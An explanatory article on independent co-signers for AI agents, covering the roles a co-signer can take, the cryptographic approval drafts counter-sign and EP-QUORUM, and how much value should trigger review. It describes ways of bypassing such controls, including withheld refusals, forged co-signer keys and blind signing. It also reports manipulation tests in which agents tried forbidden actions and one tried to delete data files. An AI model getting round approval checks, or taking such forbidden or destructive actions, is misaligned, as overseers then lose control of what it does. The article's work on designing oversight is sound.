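# Independent co-signers for autonomous AI agents

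## What an independent co-signer is and why one is proposed for AI agents

An independent co-signer is an outside party whose approval an AI agent must obtain before a consequential action, such as a payment, takes effect. If the co-signer refuses or does not answer, the action does not go ahead. The idea comes from older arrangements that require two parties to agree before a vault opens or money moves. People have begun to propose it for AI because software now orders goods, pays suppliers, changes records and deploys new code, which is work that once went through a clerk.

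An *agent* here is an AI system that takes actions with little or no human direction at each step. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the usual design, in which a language model plans a step, the software around it carries it out and returns the result, and the loop repeats. The *operator* is the person or organisation that runs the agent and on whose behalf it acts. A *co-signer* is any party other than the agent whose approval a given action needs, and its power to stop the action by refusing or withholding approval is a *veto*.

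A co-signer is *independent* when the operator does not control it and its errors and interests differ from those of the operator and the agent. Being a legally separate company is not enough. Such a company will tend to misread the same forged invoice as the agent if it checks payments with the same language model, and it has a reason to approve payments if it earns a fee on every approval.

Suppose a company's purchasing agent proposes 1,000 payments a day averaging $2,000, for a total of $2 million. Twenty of them exceed $25,000 each, so together they make up more than a quarter of the total. Five in every 1,000 are wrong because the agent pays the same invoice twice, sends money to a fraudster's account, or buys something nobody in the company wanted. If the wrong payments are of average size and nobody recovers them, the company loses $10,000 a day.

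### Checks that resemble a co-signature

The confirmation button is the closest thing to an independent co-signer. Walmart announced in October 2026 that shoppers would be able to set spending limits and require their own approval before an agent completes a purchase, as Cross reports in *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* (2026). This lets customers check whether a purchase fits what they want, which they are best placed to judge. But the customer is the operator here, so the approval offers little to anyone who distrusts the operator, and a customer fooled by a fake shop will approve the purchase anyway. The record of the approval is often weak too. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a draft for a technical standard, describes the typical human approval as a click stored in an alterable database controlled by whoever runs the approval system. Another draft, *counter-sign*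 (2026), adds that in many designs the service that asked for the approval could also have fabricated it.

Approval by a colleague inside the operator can catch more. A second employee in the purchasing department may know the supplier and has no particular reason to cover up someone else's slip. But both employees answer to the same boss and read the same internal records, and a manager who badly wants a payment made can pressure both. This kind of approval protects a company against its own staff and agent, but does much less for a supplier, lender or regulator worried about the company itself.

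Many operators also run an automatic rule filter, which intercepts the agent's commands and blocks forbidden ones, such as payments to certain countries or more than 200 payments an hour. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) points out in *Governing Actions, Not Agents* that such a filter works only with the name of the tool, the values the agent passed to it and the shape of the reply, while the fact that decides whether the action is right, such as whether a licence is still valid or software passed its tests, is held in another organisation's system. An independent co-signer may also be software, but the filter differs in that the operator writes it, can rewrite it, and usually connects it to no outside source of facts.

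An auditor reviews actions after they have happened. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, discusses this approach under the name "compromise recording" and compares it to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet. A thief can still get the papers, but the owner will find the cabinet smashed. That is enough when the owner can then repair the damage, for instance by drawing up a new battle plan to replace a leaked one. But an auditor of the purchasing agent might find all five of the day's wrong payments and recover none of them. The tutorial adds that computer systems rarely relied on compromise recording, because a clever attacker can undo the traces.

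Corporate identity systems have recently added another role, the sponsor. To create an agent identity in Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's system for managing agents' identities and access, a company must name a sponsor, usually a business owner, product manager or team lead. The sponsor decides whether the company still needs the agent, requests access on its behalf, and can disable it. Microsoft's reason, given in separate guidance, is that without a named sponsor and a technical owner, no human is accountable when an agent accumulates excessive permissions or behaves strangely during a security incident. The sponsor answers for the agent's existence and access but not for its individual acts, and the sponsor of the purchasing agent could go a year without seeing one of its payments. The sponsor can also be a group whose members all hold the sponsor's rights, which makes it less clear who is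 accountable.

### What the co-signer vouches for

A signature alone shows only that somebody signed. The signer's responsibility can range from almost nothing to the whole loss, and in proposals for co-signing, the co-signer tends to have one of four quite different jobs.

A *witness* attests that the agent proposed this exact action at this time and that a record of it exists. This is quick and needs no judgement. *EP Authorization Receipts* complains that auditors, trading partners and regulators must rely on logs produced by the party they are examining, and a witness addresses that problem. If no payment can go out without the witness's signature, the company also cannot make payments off the books and delete the evidence later. However, a witness does not block an action for being wrong, so all five bad payments would still go through, though they would be well recorded.

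The *rule-checker* tests an action against conditions set in advance. Salfeld-Nebgen bases a governance model on this role and takes the prescribing of controlled drugs as a precedent. Nobody supervises the physician's reasoning, but the prescription needs a verified patient record, a drug-interaction clearance and a valid registration, each from a different authority. In the software version, the agent can plan freely but can't execute actions itself. It must get a signed statement from an independent service for each condition, and a program with fixed rules then permits the action or, by default, refuses it. To release new code, for example, the agent needs passing tests that cover at least 80 percent of the code, two code-review approvals, no unresolved comments, and a security scan free of serious flaws.

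For the purchasing agent, the conditions might be a matching purchase order, a delivery note and an invoice number that the company has not paid before. These would stop the double payment but not a fully documented order for something useless. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that a valid signature shows only that a source vouched for a fact, not that the fact is true, and that an agent can break a harmful goal into steps that each satisfy the rules. Someone also has to write the right rules. Because every statement takes time to collect, the model suits a few high-stakes actions better than many routine ones.

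A co-signer acting as a *judge of the merits* decides whether a payment should happen at all. Only a co-signer in this role can catch an order nobody wanted, or a plausible new supplier whose story has inconsistencies. It is also the most demanding role. The judge needs to know the company's plans, which the company may not want to share with an outsider, and will sometimes refuse a proper payment. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes two further difficulties for anyone who oversees agents: people tend to defer to automated systems, and a weaker AI reviewer may fail to detect what a stronger agent is doing wrong. Companies are also normally free to make foolish purchases, and a judge with a veto takes away some of that freedom.

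A *guarantor* promises to pay if the action goes wrong. Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes a similar arrangement for the highest of three tiers of agent registration, which would require a surety bond. A surety bond is a third party's promise to pay up to a fixed sum if the party it backs fails to meet its obligations. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) prices individual actions as an underwriter would, but only those that change something outside the agent, such as a ledger or a legal commitment, and that the agent cannot freely reverse on its own.

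A guarantor compensates the victim, and having its own money at stake gives it a reason to check carefully. But checking can cost more than it saves. If wrong payments cost $10,000 a day and finding them would cost $15,000, the guarantor does better to charge a premium, approve everything and pay the claims. That may be a good outcome for commercial losses, but it is a poor one when the harm is a wrong prescription or a leaked patient file.

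### Why agents, and why an outsider

One argument for co-signing is that an agent cannot be punished as a person can. A human buyer who diverts payments can lose a job, savings or liberty. An agent has none of these to lose and, as Chan and colleagues note, is not a legal entity. Requiring a co-signer would directly involve someone who has something to lose. One objection is that the operator already does. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) observe that tort law, property law and the treatment of corporations as legal persons can already secure accountability for what agents do. The argument is therefore strongest where the operator has no money, is out of reach or is unknown.

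When an AI agent causes harm, it may be unclear who was operating it. *How to Count AIs*, by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, illustrates this with a story set in 2030. A man accepts his AI agent's offer to speed up his home internet. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult models from several other companies. Three months later the FBI is at his door because one of these systems routed his traffic through a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that authorised the routing. The paper calls the task of tying each such act to a human principal "thin" identification. In a real case, the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 eventually proved to be OpenAI's, but Hadfield and colleagues expect that later attacks could be harder to attribute. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha,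 Myint and colleagues, 2026), current technical standards can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it.

Both a co-signer and a registry could turn away agents that have no identifiable person behind them, but a registry checks each agent once, while a co-signer checks every payment. If traceability were the only problem, registration would therefore be more efficient. In the design that came out of Hadfield's workshop, an agent registers with a third party and receives an identifier that works much like a licence plate. It reveals nothing by itself, but someone with good reason can have it traced to a legal person.

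The strongest reason for requiring a signature in advance seems to be that some actions cannot be undone, so the check has to come first. *Never the Number* (2026), a paper about AI systems whose answers people take as fact, notes that a correct figure can later contradict a wrong one, whereas an executed action "has already happened". Identifying the agent or filing a lawsuit afterwards does not retrieve money from an emptied account.

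This is still only a reason to require some kind of prior approval. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, also requires explicit confirmation of high-risk and irreversible acts, but accepts it from the user or the organisation that owns the agent. The case for seeking approval outside the organisation comes from an older tradition.

### From two keys to agent infrastructure

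Businesses have long split a transaction among several people, so that one orders the goods, another receives them and a third pays. This practice, called separation of duties, means that a thief needs an accomplice. The two-person rule is stricter and requires two authorised people to both be present and both act. In a Minuteman missile crew, each officer checks the launch order against a sealed code. The codes are kept in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one of them. The slots for the two launch keys are too far apart for one person to reach both.

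Saltzer and Schroeder included the principle in their design rules for computer security as "separation of privilege", crediting R. Needham with pointing out its relevance in 1973. They wrote that once a mechanism needs two keys, distinct programs, organisations or individuals can hold them, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to defeat it. Two keys inside one company guard against a dishonest employee or a faulty agent. But if the company itself is dishonest, or a forger has deceived everyone in it, only a key held by another organisation helps.

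The US government's catalogue of security controls lists the same device as dual authorization. Its guidance, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. It also advises organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when an immediate response is needed for safety.

The analogy with missile crews somewhat overstates how well a co-signer can check a request. Both officers have all the evidence and only need to decide whether the code matches. A co-signer reviewing an invoice usually knows less than the agent that sent it and, unless its role is confined to fixed rules, has a vaguer question to answer.

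Most of the recent proposals fit a framework from Chan and colleagues, who define *agent infrastructure* as technical systems and shared protocols, external to agents, that shape how agents interact with the world. They compare it to traffic lights, which make roads safer by means other than training drivers. Such infrastructure would attribute actions to people, shape agents' interactions, and detect and remedy harm. A co-signer mainly serves the second function. It is a special case of what they call an oversight layer, which combines a monitor that detects when an agent's action needs attention with a way for someone to step in and reject the action. The user, a manager or a trusted automated system can fill that role. With an independent co-signer, whoever fills it works for neither the agent nor its operator.

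Chan and colleagues suggest that the market may supply too little oversight, because AI companies could hesitate to let users limit activities that earn the companies money. They also discuss certification, in which an outside body vouches for an agent's properties in general. Their example is TRUSTe, later TrustArc, which sold privacy seals to websites and often carried out none of the checks it claimed to make. According to one analysis they cite, sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. A company that co-signs payments could also fail to make the checks it promises.

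As of early December 2026, no general regime in law or industry practice appears to require an outside signature on agents' consequential actions. Official moves so far concern the operator's own controls. Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that in October a global financial watchdog told firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when agents must seek human approval. It did not call for that approval to come from an independent party. *AI Agent Governance*, an article by the compliance vendor Policy Authority, reports that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority took the position on 24 November that existing obligations apply in full to firms whose agents move money. Cross writes that some large American banks block unauthorised third-party agents from moving customers' funds, but this only determines which agents may access an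 account. The closest things to a working co-signature are a proof-of-concept program that Salfeld-Nebgen published in May and the two draft standards from July. The standards specify how an outsider might sign, but nobody is obliged to adopt them.

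## How a co-signature is requested, given and checked

Both draft standards rely on hashes and digital signatures. A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always produces the same fingerprint, and changing a single digit of a payment produces a completely different one. A *digital signature* needs a pair of linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key. Software combines the private key with the document's hash to make the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the document and that nobody has altered it since. This check does not reveal who holds the private key, so somebody also has to keep a reliable list of who owns each key.

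### A $40,000 payment

Suppose the purchasing agent wants to pay a supplier $40,000 for a pump. The company has arranged with its bank that any payment above $25,000 needs two approvals, one from the company's financial controller and one from an outside co-signer.

The agent first writes a request, called an "Intent" in *counter-sign*. It contains the action, a plain-language summary of it, a risk tier, the permitted approvers and their keys, the number of approvals needed, a deadline, and the outcome if the deadline passes. The agent's signature on the request lets everyone see where it came from, but gives the agent no authority to pay.

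A coordinating service delivers the request to both approvers, the controller and the co-signer. Each reads the payment on a phone or computer and signs it with a private key that stays on that device. The service never holds those keys, so an intruder who took it over could not sign for either approver.

In *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), a later revision of the EP receipts draft, each approver signs a small record that includes the hash of the payment, the exact version of the company's approval policy, the name of the receiving service (here, the bank), random numbers for one-time use, and an expiry time. If a fraudster changes the supplier's account number after the approvals, the hash no longer matches. Naming the bank stops anyone from presenting the approvals to a different one. The random numbers let the bank recognise approvals it has already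 used. Otherwise, two genuine signatures could release $40,000 twice. In the draft's example, a $2.4 million wire transfer, approvals expire after fifteen minutes.

The bank then checks everything again. It recalculates the hash from the payment it is about to make, verifies both signatures, looks up both keys, and confirms that the signers are the ones its own copy of the policy requires. Schrock allows three results: satisfied, refuse and indeterminate. The result is indeterminate if, for example, the bank cannot reach the list of cancelled keys, and the bank must not treat that as a pass. If the checks pass, the bank marks the approvals as used and pays. This prevents double use only among systems that share the same record of used approvals, so two payment systems with separate records could each accept the same pair.

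A payment can still change after the bank has checked it. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, distinguish evidence of who an agent is, evidence that a particular request satisfies a policy, and evidence of what the computer finally did. If the bank's software verifies the approved payment and then rereads the account number from a file that the agent can edit, the money can go to the wrong account even though both approvals are genuine. The bank can avoid this by making the payment with the same data it verified.

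The same researchers built a prototype that lets an agent prove its request satisfies a policy without revealing the private data behind it. This might suit a company that wants an outside rule-checker but does not want to disclose its records. The prototype leaves out one part of their model, the circumstances when the request is made, which are often what a co-signer most needs to know.

Co-signing differs from issuing a *mandate*, a statement signed in advance that sets out what an agent may do and within what limits. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes credentials that tell an online service whom an agent acts for and what it may do there, including spending limits. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) has the user sign the agent's scope and time window before the agent starts. A mandate to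 pay approved suppliers up to $50,000 would allow the pump payment without anyone checking it. That takes less work and is probably good enough for most payments, but it doesn't help when the agent has misread the invoice.

### Refusal and silence in counter-sign

*counter-sign* and EP-QUORUM, the receipts draft's companion on groups of approvers, are individual proposals, not adopted standards. Both are Internet-Drafts, which are working documents that individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the publisher of many of the internet's technical standards. Internet-Drafts lapse after six months unless someone updates or replaces them. Haridarman Kumaresan of Countersign Labs wrote *counter-sign* and Iman Schrock of EMILIA Protocol, Inc. wrote EP-QUORUM, and both have products to promote.

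*counter-sign* records which key belongs to whom in an enrolment registry, a log to which entries can be added but not removed. For each new entry, the newcomer must prove possession of the private key, and the organisation must vouch for the entry with a root key that the coordinating service does not hold. Kumaresan's main concern is a dishonest or compromised coordinating service, which could forge receipts under the protocol's first version. Software for the second version must reject all first-version receipts.

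When the co-signer is independent, the bigger risk may be that the company impersonates it, and the registry offers less protection against that. Because the company controls the root key, it could register its own key under the co-signer's name and then approve its own payments. To prevent this, the bank would have to get the co-signer's public key directly from the co-signer and ignore any key the company's registry lists for it.

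If any approver rejects a payment, the request fails immediately and permanently, however many others have approved it. But the refusal has to reach the bank. Suppose the policy requires any two approvals from a panel of three, and the controller and the treasurer approve but the co-signer refuses. A compromised coordinating service could forward the two approvals and withhold the refusal, and the bank would count two valid signatures and pay. This would not work if the co-signer were one of only two approvers and both had to approve, because the bank would need the co-signer's signature. A co-signer therefore has a dependable veto only when its signature is required.

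Every request has a deadline and a default outcome. If the deadline passes without an answer, the default applies and the coordinating service signs a receipt recording this. In one of the draft's examples, an agent asks to release a payout to a vendor and the only approver does not answer within 600 seconds. The default is rejection, so the payout is not made, and the reason is recorded in the log.

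Under the draft, a request that needs more than one approval may not default to approval when approvers don't respond. This is sensible, since otherwise an attacker could get a payment through by keeping the approvers busy. But the rule doesn't apply when the outside co-signer is the sole approver. Such a request could be set to default to approval, and the coordinating service could then get the payment through by never delivering the request. The draft also lets the coordinating service vouch for a sole approver's decision in place of the approver's own signature. A company that wants an effective outside check would have to rule out both options itself.

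A related weakness is that the agent's own signed request sets the approvers, the number of approvals and the default. A manipulated agent could ask for one approval where company policy requires two. The draft describes how to verify a decision but deliberately leaves policy to others, so the bank would need its own copy of the policy to notice the mismatch.

### The checks in EP-QUORUM

*Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026) addresses that weakness by requiring the receiving service to get the policy from a trusted source outside the bundle of approvals, and to reject the bundle if the policy inside it differs. The policy sets a *quorum*, the number of distinct approvals an action needs, and lists who may give them and in which role. The sample policy requires a programme officer, an authorising official and an inspector general to sign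 in that order.

The receiving service then applies ten checks. A single failure, or anything it cannot interpret, means that the quorum is not satisfied.

| Check | What has to be true | A pump payment that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The policy has a recognised format, a quorum of at least one, and a list of approvers | The list of approvers is empty |
| Signatures | Every signature presented is valid | One of the signatures is corrupt |
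| Same action | Everyone signed the hash of this payment | The controller signed for $40,000 and the co-signer for $4,000 |
| Eligible role | Each signer is on the list, in the stated role | The head of marketing signs, with a genuine key |
| Distinct people | Nobody fills two places, and whoever proposed the payment does not approve it | The controller signs twice |
| Distinct keys | No key appears twice | One phone holds the key for two listed names |
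| Threshold | Enough eligible people signed | Only the controller signed |
| Order, if the policy sets one | Signers follow the listed order, with increasing times | The co-signer's approval has an earlier time than the controller's |
| Link, if the policy asks for it | Each later signer also signed a hash of the previous completed approval | The co-signer's approval refers to some other approval by the controller |
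| Time window | All stated signing times fall within a set period, by default 15 minutes | The co-signer signs 40 minutes after the controller |

The coordinating service applies similar rules as each signature arrives, to keep ineligible signers out of the record. The receiving service must still run every check itself before acting, because it has no assurance that the coordinating service checked the signatures correctly.

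The mode determines whether the co-signer's approval is required. In threshold mode, any eligible people can fill the quorum, so an outsider on a panel of three may be optional. In ordered mode, a quorum of two means the first two people on the list. A company that wants the outsider's approval every time can place the outsider first or second, or require everyone to sign. Refusals raise the same problem as in counter-sign. Schrock makes a signed denial final and describes it as evidence that the receiving service can weigh, but none of the ten checks looks for one.

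A co-signer may want to sign last, once the controller has committed to the payment. Versions of the draft up to 03 tried to prove the signing order by linking the approvals, with each later signer including a hash of the record that the previous person was going to sign. But the coordinating service can prepare all of those records before anyone has signed. If the co-signer signed first and the controller an hour later, the service could still present the approvals in the official order, and no one could detect this from the signatures.

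In version 04, from September 2026, the co-signer's approval includes a hash of the controller's completed approval, including the signature. Nobody can calculate that hash until the controller has signed, so the co-signer's approval must have come second. The hash doesn't prove when either approval was signed, or that the co-signer looked at the controller's approval. Approvals from earlier versions can't be converted, so the signers have to sign again.

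Formal checking had not caught the flaw. In the August receipts draft, Schrock reported that a machine-checked model of the quorum had established, among other things, that the chain of approvals formed a single line without loops. This was true, but the flaw involved a different property. Schrock offers no formal proof for the replacement. The three programs that test it, in JavaScript, Python and Go, come from one team and are in one repository. Their agreement shows that the team was consistent, but an outside implementation would provide stronger evidence.

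Schrock says plainly that a satisfied quorum does not show that the action took place. It also does not rule out collusion among the signers, coercion of all of them, or one person enrolled under several names with several keys. The time window check compares times stated in the approvals themselves, so it cannot detect backdating. Adding signers may make matters worse if each assumes that another has read the request. The signatures do link each approval to a named person, which may deter some people and will help an investigator afterwards.

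The ten checks don't test whether any approver works outside the company, so three employees with three phones can satisfy all of them. The approvers' independence therefore depends on the policy, and on whoever compels the company to adopt it.

### Where a payment could go around the co-signer

A veto is only as good as the mechanism that enforces it, and there are three main mechanisms to choose from.

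A *multisignature wallet* is a cryptocurrency account that releases funds only when a set number of separate keys have signed. The computers that run the currency's network enforce the rule, so the company cannot switch it off by editing its own software. But a common set-up requires two keys out of three and gives the customer two of them, one as a backup in case the co-signer goes out of business. A company with this set-up can pay without the co-signer. Requiring two keys out of two prevents this, but losing either key then freezes the money. The wallet also protects only the money in it, so if the company keeps a second account, the agent can pay from there. Thieves have also emptied such wallets by deceiving the signers into providing genuine signatures.

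A *threshold signature* uses a single key split into shares. People who together hold enough shares can produce a signature without ever putting the key together. The signature looks like any other, so the bank doesn't need new software and may not know that a co-signer exists, but it also can't tell who took part. If the company holds enough shares, it can sign a payment without the co-signer, and so can whoever created the key if they kept a copy before splitting it. In either case, the bank would see the same signature as if the co-signer had taken part.

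Some systems reassemble the whole key from its shares each time they sign. Whoever controls the computer where this happens can then sign anything. Schrock warns that reassembling a secret proves only that enough shares came together, and forbids calling it approval under EP-QUORUM unless each share's holder has also gone through the signing procedure.

The remaining option is a *receipt*, a signed record of who approved or refused exactly which action, which is checked before the action is carried out. Its strength depends almost entirely on who checks it, and Schrock distinguishes three grades. In the strongest, the service that carries out the action checks the approvals, and only someone who controls that service can bypass them. In the middle grade, a layer of software between the agent and the service checks them. This protects against a confused or manipulated agent, but not against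 an operator who controls the code. In the weakest, the agent acts regardless of the approvals, and the receipts are for auditors.

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a rule filter of this middle grade, made by APort Technologies, that took a median of 53 milliseconds to decide on a command. In a contest with a $5,000 bounty, attackers who tried to talk the agent into forbidden actions succeeded 74.6 percent of the time under a permissive policy and failed in all 879 attempts under a restrictive one. This is good evidence that persuasion can't change what a fixed rule allows, though a stricter policy would have blocked more in any case. It is weak evidence of protection against a dishonest operator, because the design assumes that the program running the agent calls the filter every time. The filter was also meant to refer doubtful commands to a human, but that feature existed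 only in the specification.

Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose receipts that carry two signatures, one from the agent and one from the service that applied the rules. An auditor can use a receipt to rerun the decision and check whether the service followed its policy. But no outside party has approved the decision, and the design assumes the service is honest.

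The receiving service can also demand a co-signature itself. In *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, 2026), a service that receives an unusual request can reply with a challenge for that one operation. The agent takes the challenge to an authorisation server, which obtains any necessary approval. For the pump payment, the bank would require a co-signature before making the payment, regardless of what the company's own software had or had not done.

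For ordinary payments in dollars, approvals that the bank itself verifies seem the best of these options. The bank sees who approved, and the company cannot remove the check. But banks have to build it, and payments can still avoid it through any account or payment card that lacks it. Threshold signatures need no cooperation from the bank and could come into use sooner, but they hide who signed.

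### Witnesses who do not judge

In *witness cosigning*, an organisation that issues important records sends each one to many outside witnesses, and users accept the record only if enough of them have signed it. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) proposes this method for bodies such as those that vouch for the identity of websites. A thief who steals such a body's key can normally forge records in secret and show them to a single victim. If users also require signatures from many witnesses, the thief has to either control those witnesses as well or show them the forgery.

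The witnesses run quick automatic checks, such as whether the time is about right and whether each log entry follows from the last. They usually cannot tell whether a record is true. In the purchasing agent example, witnesses could sign the company's log of payments every hour. They would not know whether the company needed a pump, but their signatures would prevent the company from showing one log to its auditor and another to its lender.

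If up to *f* witnesses may be dishonest, there must be at least 3*f* + 1 witnesses in total, and a user should require 2*f* + 1 signatures on a log. With ten witnesses, of whom up to three may be dishonest, each log needs seven signatures. Two conflicting logs would need fourteen, so at least four witnesses would have to sign both. At least one of those four would be honest, and honest witnesses do not sign conflicting logs, so the two logs cannot both get enough signatures.

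Collecting thousands of separate signatures would be slow, so Syta and colleagues merge them into one. Each witness has a secret number *x* and a public key X = Gˣ. G is a publicly agreed element of a mathematical group in which calculating *x* from X is impractical. To sign a statement S, each witness picks a fresh random number *v* and sends V = Gᵛ to the organiser. The organiser multiplies the V values together, joins the product to S, hashes the result to get *c*, and sends *c* to the witnesses. Each witness replies with *r* = *v* − *cx*, and the organiser adds up the replies.

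The pair (*c*, *r*) is the joint signature. To check it, a user multiplies the witnesses' public keys together to get a joint X and calculates GʳXᶜ. The terms containing *cx* cancel, which leaves the joint V. The user then hashes V with S, and the result must equal *c*, which it won't if anyone has altered S. When a witness is offline, the organiser leaves its key out and records its absence, so the user can decide whether too many were missing. In tests, about 8,000 witnesses could sign a statement in roughly two seconds.

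The design also lets witnesses who want to check more thoroughly but run out of time sign anyway, continue checking, and raise an alarm later. Syta and colleagues suggest separate signatures for "seen" and "validated" to keep the record accurate. The distinction matters for co-signing payments. A witness that runs out of time should still sign, because its purpose is to make the record public, but a co-signer with a veto should withhold its signature. A bank that treated a witness's signature as an approval would be relying on a check that nobody had made.

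Witnesses could also become useful if signatures turn out to be easier to forge than assumed. Both drafts use elliptic-curve signatures. *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic found a weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography in October 2026 and that OpenAI reproduced much of the result in November. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that the two companies have not disclosed what an attack would cost and see no immediate threat to the public. But both companies plan to move their own systems to newer methods in the first half of 2027.

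Approval records have to last longer than that. In July, before the discovery, Schrock (2026) noted in *Long-Term, Crypto-Agile Preservation of Authorization Evidence (EP-EVIDENCE-RECORD)* that regulations can require firms to keep such records for five or six years, and that today's signatures may become open to attack within that time. A forger could then produce an approval for the pump payment and date it to 2026, and the signature alone would not expose the forgery. If outside witnesses had kept copies of the 2026 log, an investigator could see that the approval was not in it.

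### What a valid signature cannot show

Even an unforgeable signature does not show that the signer saw the true content. The controller's phone might display $40,000 for the pump supplier while the software signs a payment to someone else. Schrock calls this kind of deception "the gravest risk in this protocol". The controller would then be *blind signing*, which means approving something whose real content one cannot see or does not check. The draft requires signing software to generate the display from the same data it signs. For large payments, it also requires a second display of the amount and recipient, from a source that the coordinating service does not control, so that an attacker has to falsify both displays. A bank can also ask for evidence that the text prepared for display matched the payment. If the phone itself is compromised, none of these measures proves what appeared on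 its screen.

The display can also accurately show a false request, for example if the supplier's invoice is forged. The agent may add a reason of up to 280 characters, which someone who has manipulated the agent can use to reassure the approvers. Schrock therefore requires software to mark the reason as an unverified claim and to show every approver the same one. If the reasons could differ, the controller might read that the co-signer's firm had recommended the supplier, while the co-signer might read that the controller had met the supplier.

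A signature also doesn't show whether the approver understood the request. The coordinating service can record when an approver first opened the request and when they signed, and an interval of one second suggests habitual approval. But a long interval might only mean that the approver was away. The times also come from the coordinating service, whose operator may have reasons to make the reviews look careful.

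Finally, the signature does not show that the signer was free to refuse. A controller pressured by a manager produces the same signature as one who approves willingly. An outside co-signer is harder for the manager to pressure, unless the co-signer's firm depends on the company for much of its income. Because *counter-sign* offers only "approve" and "reject", a signer who gives in cannot record that the approval was unwilling.

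## Which actions need a co-signature, and what waiting costs

The pump payment needed an outside signature because it exceeded the $25,000 limit the company had agreed with its bank. A lower limit would catch more wrong payments, but each extra request takes up a reviewer's time, delays the agent, and makes the reviewer more likely to approve out of habit. Schrock advises reserving quorums for rare actions, but a company must still decide which actions those should be.

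### Where rules already ask for a second approval

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires something close to a co-signature for remote biometric identification. If a system matches a face in a camera feed to a name, for example, the organisation using it may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum work if it considers the requirement disproportionate. Both people can work for the organisation that runs the system, so the rule does not require an independent second opinion. The rule does not apply yet because the EU has delayed the Act's main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation*.

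For agents that move money, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, recommended "human approval or dual authorisation for transactions above a certain value" in a consultation report published on 10 June 2026. Design Pty Ltd, which is developing a signing device, quotes this passage in its *Response to Consultation* and objects that the FSB did not specify how firms should record or verify that approval.

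The FSB took a different view of an agent's other decisions. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the June report described six models of human oversight and favoured "human-in-command" for agents. In that model, people set limits on what an agent may do but do not approve its individual decisions. The FSB favoured it because an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and make a mistake at any of them, and nobody can review them all.

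The final guidance, which Reuters covered in October, calls for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses. It also drops the draft's suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", on the grounds that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes all twelve FSB practices as voluntary.

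EU payments law may also keep customers involved in purchases their agents make. It generally requires customers to authenticate online payments, but makes an exception for merchant-initiated transactions (MITs), which a merchant initiates under a standing agreement such as a subscription. In *An agent's purchase is not an MIT*, Berryman (2026) argues that a purchase the customer asked an agent to make does not qualify for this exception under the text the Council of the EU adopted on 29 October, which is not yet law. Customers could still give each merchant a standing mandate, but that is of little use for an agent that compares shops.

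### Value, reversibility, novelty and harm to outsiders

A simple calculation shows roughly where a limit on value should lie. Let *c* be the full cost of one review, including the delay. Let *p* be the probability that a payment is wrong, *d* the share of wrong payments that the reviewer catches, and *u* the share of the money that the company could not recover afterwards. Reviewing a payment of *x* dollars then saves *p* × *d* × *u* × *x* on average, so the review is worthwhile when

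*x* > *c* / (*p* × *d* × *u*).

Suppose a review costs $50, five payments in 1,000 are wrong, the reviewer catches half of them, and the company recovers no money from those that go through. The break-even limit is then $20,000, so a limit of $25,000 is about right for the purchasing agent. Reviewing all 1,000 payments would cost $50,000 a day and prevent at most $10,000 of losses.

The formula also shows why value alone is a poor test. If the bank can usually recover three-quarters of a mistaken payment, *u* falls to 0.25 and the limit rises to $80,000. For a cryptocurrency transfer, which nobody can reverse, the limit stays at $20,000. Erik P observes in *Response to Consultation* that ways of reversing an action are well developed for financial transactions, rare for emails and publications, and nonexistent for physical movements. Some irreversible actions have no price. DIGIT describes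 tests at a large life insurer in which people could manipulate agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files, an action that no dollar limit would have sent to a co-signer.

Reversibility should also determine what happens when the check is unavailable. Erik P proposes refusing financial, identity-related and irreversible actions in that case, while letting minor reversible ones rely on a recent approval until it expires. Robots and industrial machines need different treatment because a sudden shutdown can be dangerous. They should lose the ability to make high-energy movements but keep their sensors and communications running.

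Mistakes are more likely when an action is new. If one in 20 first payments to a new bank account is wrong, *p* is 0.05 and the limit falls to $2,000. A changed account number for a known supplier should also count as new, since a fraudster impersonating the supplier has to change that number to receive the money.

The formula counts only the company's own losses, so it leaves out harm to outsiders. An agent might pay $200 for a stranger's home address, which is below any sensible limit on value. A company that sets its own limits will tend to set them too high for actions that harm someone else. The party at risk, or a regulator acting for it, therefore has a better claim than the company to choose which of these actions need approval.

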